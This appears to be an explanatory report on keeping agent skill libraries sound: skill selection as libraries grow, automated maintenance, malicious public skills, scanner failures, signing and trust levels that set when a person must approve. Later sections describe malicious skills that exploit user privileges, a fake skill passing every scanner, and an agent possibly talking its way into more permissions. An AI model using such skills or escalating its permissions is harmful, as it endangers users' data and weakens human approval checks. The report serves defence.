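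Using varied judges makes it harder to exploit one model's preferences. Each judge adds to the running cost, however, and in Kohli's experiment the first five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as all nine. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five models reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Researchers disagree about how much better ways of combining votes can help. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) improved on majority voting by giving less weight to judges whose errors coincide. Kohli, however, found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

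Requiring evidence makes the judge look beyond the skill's own claims. With VeriHarness, choosing among ten attempts cost $1.44 per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 for Claude Opus 4.8, and correcting the chosen attempt cost about three times as much. Producing the attempts was more expensive, at roughly $40 for ten (over $100,000 for about 26,000). OpenSkill needs about 750,000 tokens and 39 minutes to create the skills for one task. This much money and time may be easy to justify for a skill that agents will use thousands of times, but they help little if the files don't contain the deciding fact, such as the unit of measurement for a scan.

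People can audit a random sample of the skills that the judge accepted. If they check 60 and find no faults, and they would have recognised any fault present, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted skills are faulty, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. At half an hour per skill, the audit takes 30 hours. They should also sample the rejected skills to estimate how many good ones the judge rejects. Kohli cites a proof that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human-checked answers needed, so a better model judge can't remove the need for this work unless it is more capable than the model it checks.

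A random sample can easily miss a rare fault that does great damage. If three skills in a library of 1,000 are faulty, a sample of 60 has only about a one-in-six chance of including at least one of them. People should therefore read the most heavily used skills, and those that can delete files or send data, whether or not the sample includes them.

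## What has to be checked after a skill is admitted?

A skill that passed every check when it was admitted can later give wrong results, even if nobody has edited it. Li's survey lists four things that can change around a stored library: the tasks, the tools, the model that reads the skills, and the safety rules. The library also changes as agents add skills and revise ones that other skills call.

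Suppose a company's agent has a skill for reading bank statements. It takes a file exported by the bank and returns a list of payments. A second skill, for reconciling accounts, calls the first and compares the payments with the company's invoices. Both pass their tests in January. The table shows what happens to them over an invented year.

| Month | What changes | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
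|---|---|---|---|
| March | The bank adds a column to its export | The reader takes the running balance for the amount paid | A test on a new export |
| May | An agent repairs the reader, which now returns pence instead of pounds | The reconciling skill treats a £40 payment as £4,000 | A test of both skills together |
| July | The company switches to a new model | The new model skips a check that the instructions only suggest | A run of the whole skill with the new model |
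| September | An agent adds a skill for credit-card statements, described as "Reads statements" | The agent loads it for bank statements | A test of which skill the agent picks |

Rerunning the reader's January tests would miss most of these problems. In March, the tests would pass because the old code still works on the old sample file. In May, they would catch the change to pence, unless the agent had updated the expected amounts along with the code. In September, the reader would still pass every test, even though the agent has stopped loading it.

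### Picking the right skill from a growing library

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (a different Li from the survey's), measured how the September problem grows with the size of the library. A model received a list of 5 to 200 short skill descriptions and a task written to fit exactly one of them, and had to name that skill. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted a curve to the results:

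share chosen correctly = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ is about 92 and γ is 1.72. If α is 0.97, the curve gives an accuracy of 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200.

Similar skills seem to cause most of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models were always right. When the 20 were ten pairs of similar skills, such as "calculate sum" and "compute average", accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. The largest library also contained similar skills, with five versions of each of 40 kinds. Both models scored about 20% on it, which is what a model would score if it always found the right kind and then guessed among the five versions.

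These models are from 2024, so the exact sizes probably don't apply to current ones, but newer models make the same kind of error. *Skill++* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 picked five skills for each of up to 198 programming requests, using only the skills' names and descriptions. Each request needed three to five particular skills. As the library grew from 27 skills to 731, the share of requests for which the model picked every needed skill fell from 92.5% at the first measurement to 36.4%. Of the 115 requests it had handled correctly when their skills first became available, 62 failed at the end, although nobody had changed those skills.

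Most of the 200 errors analysed took one of two forms. In substitution (46.0%), a similar new skill takes the place of the right one. For example, a new skill for writing biology papers may have the same description as an existing skill for writing AI papers. In crowding (41.5%), general or redundant skills fill the five places and leave no room for one that the task needs.

*Skill++* addresses this by rewriting the name and description of each new skill before it enters the library, leaving older skills unchanged. A model compares the new skill with the most similar existing one and writes a description that starts with how the two differ. It adds a short list of related tasks that the skill doesn't cover, and makes the name more specific if it overlaps with an older name. The credit-card skill's description might then be "Reads credit-card statements. Does not cover bank statements."

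With these descriptions and a library of 731 skills, the model picked every needed skill for 76.3% of requests. Substitution almost disappeared and crowding fell by about half. The new skills came first for 56.9% of the requests written for them, up from 51.9% under their original descriptions. In the Codex harness, the average over the growing library rose by 34.3 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 11.1 points with GPT-5.6 Sol.

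The test deliberately added look-alike skills, so the model's choices may worsen more slowly with an ordinary library. It also measured only which skills the model chose, not whether the agent then completed the task. Still, this kind of check takes little enough compute to run after every addition. The harness can keep a list of old requests with the skills they need, and have the model choose again from the enlarged library without carrying out the tasks.

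### From a failed task to a repaired skill

Maintenance is the work of finding such faults and removing them from the library. A full procedure has six steps:

1. For every task, record which skills the agent retrieved, which versions they were, which ones it used and how the task ended.
2. When results fall, read the failed trajectories and find the cause. It may be the skill, something the skill depends on, or the choice of the wrong skill.
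3. Make the smallest change that removes the cause: repair the procedure, narrow the description, merge duplicates, rank the skill lower or remove it.
4. Rerun the old tests, with a new one that reproduces the failure.
5. Compare the changed skill with the earlier version on the same tasks, and restore the earlier version if results have fallen.
6. Keep the replaced version and the reason for the change.

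The second step is easy to get wrong if the records show only whether tasks succeeded. The reconciling skill's success rate falls in May because of a fault in the reader. If an agent compensates by making the reconciling skill divide every amount by 100, the skill will break again once somebody fixes the reader. Shi and colleagues found that a series of sensible edits can gradually spoil a skill, so keeping earlier versions also matters.

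Restoring an earlier version doesn't always undo the damage. If the January version of the reader were restored in July, it would return amounts in pounds again, but it would take them from the wrong column, because the bank's file has changed since January. If an agent has meanwhile adapted the reconciling skill to pence, restoring the reader alone would also make a £40 payment look like 40 pence. A library therefore needs to record which versions worked together, so that it can restore them as a set.

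### Technical debt in SkillOps

In software engineering, technical debt means shortcuts and neglected defects that make later work harder. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, apply the term to skill libraries and describe a system that looks for such defects between tasks. It gives each skill a contract with five parts. For the statement reader, these might be:

- a precondition: the file is an export from this bank;
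- an operation: the script;
- an artifact: a list of payments in pounds;
- a validator: the payments must add up to the change in the balance;
- known failure modes: files with missing columns.

SkillOps then links the skills in a graph. The four kinds of link show that a skill needs another's output, that the output has the right type, that two skills are duplicates, and that two skills are alternative ways of reaching the same goal. SkillOps uses the graph and the logs to work out how often each skill has helped, how often it has failed, whether it has duplicates, whether its inputs and outputs fit those of its neighbours, and whether it lacks a validator.

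Most repairs follow fixed rules. SkillOps merges skills with identical contents and restores a missing script from an intact copy. If a skill has no validator, it takes one from a matching skill. If a skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input, SkillOps inserts an adapter, a small conversion step. In the May example, an adapter could turn pence back into pounds, provided the contracts record the unit.

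One SkillOps pass over 2,000 skills needed nine model calls and cost about a quarter of a cent. It costs so little because SkillOps doesn't run each skill on test tasks. SkillOps would detect the bank's new column only if failures appeared in the log. Even then, it could restore the script only from a copy, which would have the same fault.

The measured benefit of maintenance is small. When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to seven other agents, the agents' success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. SkillOps' own planner succeeded on 79.5% of ALFWorld's household tasks with maintenance and 71.9% without it, but an ordinary planner using GPT-4o-mini also reached 79.5% when given the same details about each task. In these ALFWorld tests, a plan counted as a success if its steps exactly matched a reference plan, and the agent never carried them out. The skills came from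 SkillsBench, and people had written them for jobs such as flood statistics and pivot tables.

For larger libraries, Song and colleagues added copies with planted faults, including duplicates, missing validators and mismatched outputs. SkillOps' rules are designed to detect these same faults. The experiments therefore show that the rules can run on a large library with few resources, but provide little evidence of how many faults they would find in a library that agents had used for a year.

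### Pruning and voting

Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of maintenance more directly in *AutoRefine*. Their agent learns to plan trips and saves both skills and subagents, which are small agents for recurring parts of the work. After 10 tasks, and again each time the number of tasks doubles, the system scores everything it has saved, removes the lowest-scoring fifth and merges near-duplicates.

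Without this maintenance, the pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1% and the store grew to 108 entries, 4.5 times as many. By the end, the agent used only 8% of the entries it retrieved, compared with 71% in the maintained store. The difference in pass rate is eight of 180 tasks and could be chance. The difference in use is far too large to be chance, and means the agent was mostly retrieving entries it didn't need.

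The unpruned store did better on one measure. Its plans met all of a traveller's explicit requirements, such as a budget or a ban on driving, in 44.4% of cases, compared with 38.9% for the pruned store. The difference is ten tasks, slightly more than the overall loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger store still contained advice for particular cases, which pruning would have removed.

In *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the agent's trajectories and votes skills up or down. A skill with a negative vote total, or with poor results on the tasks that retrieved it, goes to a "graveyard", where the agent can no longer load it. The table shows how one library for spreadsheet tasks developed with the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

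| Stage | Active skills | Added | Votes down | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | – | – | 17.5 |
| After round 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 17.5 |
| After round 2 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 30.0 |
| After a final revision | 11 | 2 | 2 | 36.4 (new tasks) |

Doubling the library in the first round didn't improve accuracy, which rose only in the second round, after more votes against weak skills. But the first round also included three such votes, and the second added two skills, so it's unclear which change caused the improvement. The library's gain was 6.4 points, much less than the rise from 17.5% to 36.4% suggests, because the 36.4% comes from a different set of tasks, on which the agent scored 30.0% with no skills.

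Hu and colleagues provide better evidence by switching off parts of the system, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The full system scored 56.5% on spreadsheets, compared with 50.4% without the graveyard. SELM also tests each revised library on separate tasks and keeps the old library unless the new one scores higher, which works as an automatic rollback. Without this check, accuracy fell to 42.5%, slightly below the 44.3% the agent scored with no skills.

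The graveyard blocks only the names of retired skills. A model that makes the same mistake again can save the faulty skill under a new name, so the library should also keep the test that the retired skill failed.

### Rare but necessary skills

A rule that removes little-used skills can remove ones that the company will need badly. AutoRefine's score shows how this happens. If the agent has retrieved a skill r times, used it u times and succeeded on s of those tasks, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

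score = (s/u) × log(1 + u) × (1 + u/r).

Suppose a skill for restoring a database from a backup has been retrieved and used twice, and worked both times. With natural logarithms, its score is 1 × 1.10 × 2 = 2.2. A skill for formatting reports has been retrieved 100 times and used 50 times, with 25 successes. Its score is 0.5 × 3.93 × 1.5 = 2.9. The system would remove the backup skill first. It also gives any new, unused skill a score of zero.

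A skill's success rate depends on the difficulty of its tasks as well as on how much the skill helps. SELM scores a skill's usefulness with a running average of the results on every task for which the agent retrieved it. Suppose an agent completes one kind of task 10% of the time without a skill and 30% of the time with it. The skill triples the success rate, but its score will settle near 0.3. A useless skill that the agent loads only for easy tasks could score 0.9. Separating a skill's effect from task difficulty requires a paired evaluation, which compares results on the same tasks with and without the skill.

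SkillOps avoids part of this problem by retiring a little-used skill only if the library contains a duplicate. Hermes moves skills to an archive, so a mistaken removal can be reversed. But somebody still has to notice that the skill is missing, and if it is a backup skill, they may not notice until the middle of an emergency. It is safer to exempt backup skills from automatic removal and test them on a schedule, even if agents rarely use them.

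### Agents trained together with their skills

Some developers train an agent's model and its skill library together. They adjust the model's weights while it practises with the skills, then keep the skill changes that help the current model. In October, Feng, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the skills change after training ends (*Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, 2026).

They kept each trained model fixed and had GPT-4o alter the text of its skills in one of three ways: rewording them without changing the meaning, making them incomplete or cluttered, or replacing the strategy with a wrong one. For each task, the agent received the same skills as before, so only their contents differed. The table shows success rates in per cent.

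| Method and tasks | Original skills | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| SkillRL, shopping | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| ReSkill, science | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| ReSkill, household | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| Evolving-RL, websites | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 |
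| ARISE, mathematics | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

In each of the six cases, the most damaging change removed between 4.9 and 12.6 points, or 52% to 93% of the gain from the skills. Rewording did more harm than the other two changes in three of the cases. ReSkill's skills for household tasks had raised success by 13.6 points, and rewording them removed 12.6 of those points. The agent still did better with altered skills than with none in every case.

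GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some skills while rewording them, which would make the agents look more fragile than they are. Feng and colleagues found that rewording changed the outcome of 13% to 23% of tasks, whereas running the same agent twice with the same skills changed 6% to 8%. Sensitivity to at least one kind of change grew during training in five of the six cases. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because changes to skills can hurt an agent more once it has learned to rely on them.

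Most agents load skills into a model that wasn't trained on them, so these figures don't apply to an ordinary SKILL.md library. But when developers do train the model on its skills, even tidying a skill's wording calls for a new test, including when someone has compared the two versions and found that they mean the same.

### Retesting what a change can reach

Rechecking everything after each change soon becomes too expensive. Suppose a library has 500 skills with 20 test tasks each, and every run costs 10 cents. Comparing the old library with the new one takes 500 × 20 × 2 = 20,000 runs and costs $2,000. If the library changes every day, rechecking it would cost $2,000 a day.

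Dependency-based retesting covers only the skills that a change can affect. After an edit to the statement reader, the harness traces the calls backwards to the reconciling skill, which calls the reader, and the month-end skill, which calls the reconciling skill. Testing all three skills takes 3 × 20 × 2 = 120 runs and costs $12. If the reader is code and returns exactly the same output as before on a good range of stored files, the harness can reasonably skip the other two.

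When many skills are affected, SkillOps has a formula that could decide the order. It combines a skill's own risk with the highest risk among the skills whose output it uses:

risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among those skills

Suppose α is 0.5, the reader's risk is 0.8 after the edit, and the other two skills have risks of 0.1 on their own. The reconciling skill's risk becomes 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, and the month-end skill's becomes 0.05 + 0.225 = 0.275, so the reconciling skill comes first. When Song and colleagues removed this calculation from SkillOps, success fell by only half a point, or about one task in 185. They explain that the planner didn't yet use the validators the system added because of the calculation, so the experiment barely tested the idea.

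A graph of calls between skills also misses some of the changes in the bank example. The bank's export format isn't a skill, so the library also has to list outside dependencies, such as file formats, websites and software packages. Most changes to these won't be announced, but a scheduled test on a freshly downloaded statement would catch the new column within a day or so. The credit-card skill and the reader skill don't call each other, so the harness also has to repeat the selection test for skills with similar descriptions.

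A new model affects every skill, so the graph can't narrow down which ones to retest. As in a human audit, the most heavily used and most dangerous skills should be retested first, followed by a random sample of the rest. If several skills in the sample fail, the whole library needs retesting. Until the tests are finished, the company can keep using the old model for the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

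## What do scanning, signing and certification add?

Suppose the company publishes its statement reader and a bookkeeper at another firm downloads it. The company knows which bank's files it wrote the skill for, which tests the skill passed and which model it used, but the bookkeeper has only the folder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that a skill's scripts run with the user's full privileges, so they can usually open, change or send any file the bookkeeper can.

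### A million public skills

By October 2026, people had published 1 million skills and installed skills nearly 280 million times, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Many skills are in public collections such as ClawHub (the registry for the agent OpenClaw) and Skills.sh (which lists skills that their authors keep on GitHub).

A small share of public skills are malicious. The security company ESET (2026) examined 900,000 skills between March and May and found more than 3,000 malicious ones, or about 1 in 300. Liu and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a skill only after it had misbehaved in an isolated environment and two people had reviewed it. They confirmed 157 out of 98,380 (1 in 627). In a technical report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found 76 in a smaller set of 3,984 (1 in 52). One publisher can greatly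 change these rates, since a single attacker was behind 54% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

New malicious skills keep appearing. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count by the security company Acronis, which doesn't say how many skills it examined.

These figures cover only deliberate harm. Nobody has counted the public skills that contain honest mistakes, like the day-first skill, but they are probably much more common than malicious ones.

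### NVIDIA's verified skills

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes skills that teach agents to use its software, and attaches some evidence to each one:

1. A product team owns the skill and keeps the original.
2. NVIDIA scans the skill with its own scanner, SkillSpector, and fixes or blocks it if the scan reveals a serious risk.
3. NVIDIA writes a "skill card", a file that states the skill's owner, licence, dependencies, known limits and verification status.
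4. NVIDIA signs every file in the folder.
5. The skill goes into a public catalogue, which NVIDIA updates daily.

NVIDIA calls the result a verified skill. The table shows what each item establishes.

| Item | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | who is responsible for the skill | whether they tested it |
| Scan | this scanner found no unresolved serious risk in these files on that day | risks the scanner can't recognise, and ordinary mistakes |
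| Signature | NVIDIA signed these files and nobody has changed them since | whether the instructions are right |
| Card | what NVIDIA says about the skill's dependencies, limits and tests | whether those statements are true and complete |

To sign a folder, software calculates a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and signs the list of hashes with NVIDIA's private key. The recipient's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate. If anyone has changed a single character of SKILL.md, its hash no longer matches the signed one. But if NVIDIA had signed the day-first skill, recipients could confirm only that the skill came from NVIDIA and hadn't been changed, and it would still write 4 March as 04/03.

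NVIDIA's sample command for checking a signature ignores unsigned files, so a successful check covers only the files that NVIDIA signed, even if the folder contains others.

The card also needs careful reading, because the validation it lists may not cover the skill itself. NVIDIA gives the example of a skill for cuOpt, its software for planning delivery routes. The card shows who wrote the skill, what it can access, and whether anyone has validated the route optimiser on realistic problems. If the skill's instructions left out the limits on drivers' working hours, a validated optimiser could still plan routes that nobody could legally drive.

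NVIDIA calls evaluation "the next layer" and plans to measure how reliably agents load each skill at the right time, how often they complete their tasks with it and how many tokens they use. Until it publishes those results, users can learn a good deal from the "verified" label about where a skill came from and something about its safety, but very little about whether it works.

### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

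A static scanner examines a skill's files without running them. It may compare them with known malware, search for suspicious patterns such as commands that delete files, or have a model read the instructions. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. ClawHub judged 206 of these skills malicious, and the last column of the table shows how many of those each scanner had flagged.

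| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Share of all skills flagged | Malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | bundled files, for known malware | 7.7% | 150 of 206 |
| Static analysis | patterns in text and code | 6.6% | 26 of 206 |
| SkillSpector | instructions and declared permissions | 48.7% | 14 of 206 |

Together, the scanners flagged more than half of the registry. Of the flagged skills, 82% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. All three scanners missed the same 50 of the 206 malicious skills, which ClawHub identified from other information, such as where they came from.

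A model, usually GPT-5.5, makes ClawHub's verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so the verdicts aren't independent of the scanners. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the scanners disagree, but weaker evidence about which is right.

Some of the disagreement arises because a risky skill can be legitimate. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that uses the user's own login to copy meeting notes to their computer, but ClawHub judged it clean because the skill openly describes what it does. A trusted author can also publish a questionable skill. A known OpenClaw maintainer wrote a skill for controlling Roku devices, but ClawHub marked it as suspicious because its description didn't properly disclose that it could also receive commands through other channels.

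Most scan alarms turn out to be false. Liu and colleagues' static scan flagged 4,287 skills. When they ran all of these in isolation, 762 did something suspicious, and 157 of those proved malicious, or about one in every 27 flagged. They didn't run the other 94,093 skills, so they don't know how many malicious ones the scan missed.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, reduced false alarms by looking at the software project each skill belonged to. Of 2,887 cases in which two scanners had both flagged a skill, only 15 still looked suspicious after a model compared the skill with its project. This check cost about a cent per skill, but the model received only short extracts from each project, which a careful attacker could make look harmless. Two people also inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all benign, but with a sample that small, up to about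 15% of the flagged projects could still be harmful.

A typical false alarm comes from a skill that reads the access key for its own online service. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a published library, 8 of the 11 skills with a critical alarm named such a key in their metadata. The library's publishers advise users to compare each finding with the skill before acting on it.

Scanners also miss malicious skills. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best existing scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious test cases and VirusTotal flagged none. VirusTotal did much better on ClawHub, probably because it relies largely on earlier reports of malware and the test cases were new. It had also helped determine ClawHub's verdicts.

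In a small test, Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran the scanner SkillSpector, without its optional model, on 107 harmless skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 serious findings and found that 269 were false alarms and the other seven were accurate but not malicious. If the scanner had been used to decide which items to admit, it would have blocked 41 of the 107. It also blocked 9 of 10 malicious skills that they had planted.

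If 3 in 1,000 public skills are malicious, roughly ESET's rate, and this gate performs equally well on 100,000 of them, it would block 270 of the 300 malicious skills and about 38,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the blocked skills would be malicious. About 1 in 2,000 accepted skills would be malicious, compared with 1 in 333 before the scan, which is roughly a sixfold reduction. But the test used only ten planted skills, so the gate's true detection rate could be as low as 56%, which would make the reduction much smaller.

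The day-first skill would probably pass all of these scanners, because nothing in it looks dangerous.

### Keeping a reviewed skill the same

Material that a skill links to can change after a review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, June 2026) describes a security company's harmless demonstration of this.

Recipients can protect themselves by installing one specific version, identified by its hash, and updating only after a new review. This also protects them if the skill itself gets worse. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes skills on Skills.sh that became malicious after many people had installed them. One family had 1.7 million installations, though some people will have installed more than one of its skills. But recipients who stay on one version also miss repairs. A bookkeeper who kept using January's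 statement reader would get wrong payments as soon as the bank added its new column.

A publisher can also bundle the software packages and documents that a skill needs so that one signature covers everything, but this gives reviewers more to read. In Alfred and Bob's test, one rule raised 5,174 alarms about the packages bundled with two plugins, and they didn't review those packages.

Limited permissions help even when the review misses something. The statement reader only needs to read one folder and write a list of payments. If the harness blocks its internet access, even a malicious version can't send the bookkeeper's statements to anyone, though it can still return wrong amounts.

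The Agent Skills format has an optional "allowed-tools" field, which lists the tools a skill may use without further approval. It doesn't forbid other tools, and some products may not support the field. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a fuller record for each skill, including where it may write files, what privileges it assumes and which outside services and programs it needs. A harness would still have to enforce those limits.

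Recipients need a new review when the skill or its dependencies change, and a new scan when an update lets the scanner recognise new threats. They also need to hear about problems discovered later. After researchers reported the malicious skills on Skills.sh, the companies responsible removed them from the registry, but installed copies stayed on people's computers until someone deleted them.

### Levels of trust

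A harness could ask a person to approve every risky action, but people who see too many requests soon approve them without reading. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes basing the number of requests on how much evidence there is about the skill. The harness would ask only about actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or overwriting a file it has no copy of.

| Level | Evidence | When a person has to approve |
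|---|---|---|
| Unverified | none | every irreversible action |
| Declared | an authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed permissions | irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | the same, and the skill has passed a test with agents told to be destructive | as for "declared", but the harness also stops the session if its records don't match what happened |
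| Formal | a proof that a computer can check | as for "tested" |

Every skill starts as unverified, even if it has a valid signature. The operator sets the skill's verification level before the agent starts work, and the agent can't raise it. If anyone changes the skill, it must be verified again.

The test for the third level compares two lists, the changes that actually happened (D) and the irreversible actions that the harness recorded as approved and completed (S). The skill passes if

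D = S

when each entry gives the operation and its target. If the agent deletes a file without approval, D has an entry that S lacks. If the harness records a deletion that never happened, S has the extra entry. The comparison made no mistakes in 27,000 simulated runs, but the faults Metere inserted were ones that it detects by definition. The runs also don't show how many real skills would pass.

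Human approval requirements fall most at the "declared" level, where the only new evidence is that somebody has examined the skill. For example, while the form-filling skill that saves over the original file is unverified, it needs a person's approval before it overwrites the signed contract. If a signer approves "overwrite files" as one of its permissions, it no longer needs that approval, and the contract is lost.

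A "tested" skill may still do its job badly. Metere notes that a skill passes the comparison even if it writes the wrong content to the right file. A statement reader that saves every amount in pence instead of pounds could therefore reach the third level. It could even reach the fourth, which Metere calls aspirational, because that level requires only a proof that the skill stays within its permissions.

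Other proposals differ in how they express trust and who has to be trusted:

- *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) gives each skill and each agent a score from 0 to 1. Metere argues against continuous scores because an agent might talk its way into slightly more permission each time, while a fixed level requires a decision that people can audit and revoke.
- *InterSAGE* (2026) represents each skill by a signed credential tied to the agent's identity. The paper concludes that an agent then can't advertise abilities it doesn't have, but strictly the credential shows only that its issuer vouched for them.
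- *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) has the publisher send proofs along with the skill, and the recipient's software checks them again. The recipient doesn't have to trust the publisher's word, although the proofs cover only what the skill is permitted to do.

### The standard requires no verification

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic transferred the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. More than 70 agent products use the standard. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain it as individuals. Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that a steering committee from several companies will guide it.

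The standard does not require any verification. Authors don't have to test, scan or sign a skill, or even give it a version number. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap that includes security guidance for people who write and install skills, but the guidance would not be binding.

This may be a reasonable choice for a file format, since many skills never leave the company that wrote them. A registry can still set stricter rules, and a harness can refuse to load skills that lack certain evidence. ClawHub already scans skills before listing them, but signing was only a proposal when Koc and colleagues described its process in June.

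### A sample certificate

A useful certificate would combine NVIDIA's records with the result of a paired evaluation and say when that result stops being valid. The statement reader's might look like this:

```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY: the skill, tests and results are invented

Skill        bank-statement-reader, version 1.4.2
Files        hash of the complete folder: 9f2c...e71a
Issuer       Example Accounting Ltd, 1 December 2026 (signed)
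Purpose      list the payments in Example Bank's exported files
Not for      credit-card statements or other banks

Model        Example Model 5, release of 3 November 2026
Harness      Example Agent 2.8, default settings
Test set     200 exports, each from a different customer;
             nobody used them to write or choose the skill;
             an accountant checked the answers
Result       all payments correct in 178 of 200 with the skill
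             and 142 of 200 without it
             42 tasks repaired, 6 broken
             gain: 18 points (95% interval: 12 to 24)
Known fault  counted refunds as payments in 4 of the 6 broken tasks
Scan         2 serious findings; a person read both: false alarms

Permissions  read the exports folder; create one new file;
             no internet access, deleting or overwriting
Expires      1 June 2027, or earlier if the skill, model, harness
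             or bank's file format changes, or the issuer
             withdraws this certificate
```

The 18-point gain applies to this combination of skill, model and harness. A bookkeeper who uses a different model can still check the hash and enforce the permissions, but should rerun at least some of the tests before relying on the result. Even with the same model, 22 of the 200 exports were wrong, so the bookkeeper still has to check that the payments match the change in the account's balance.
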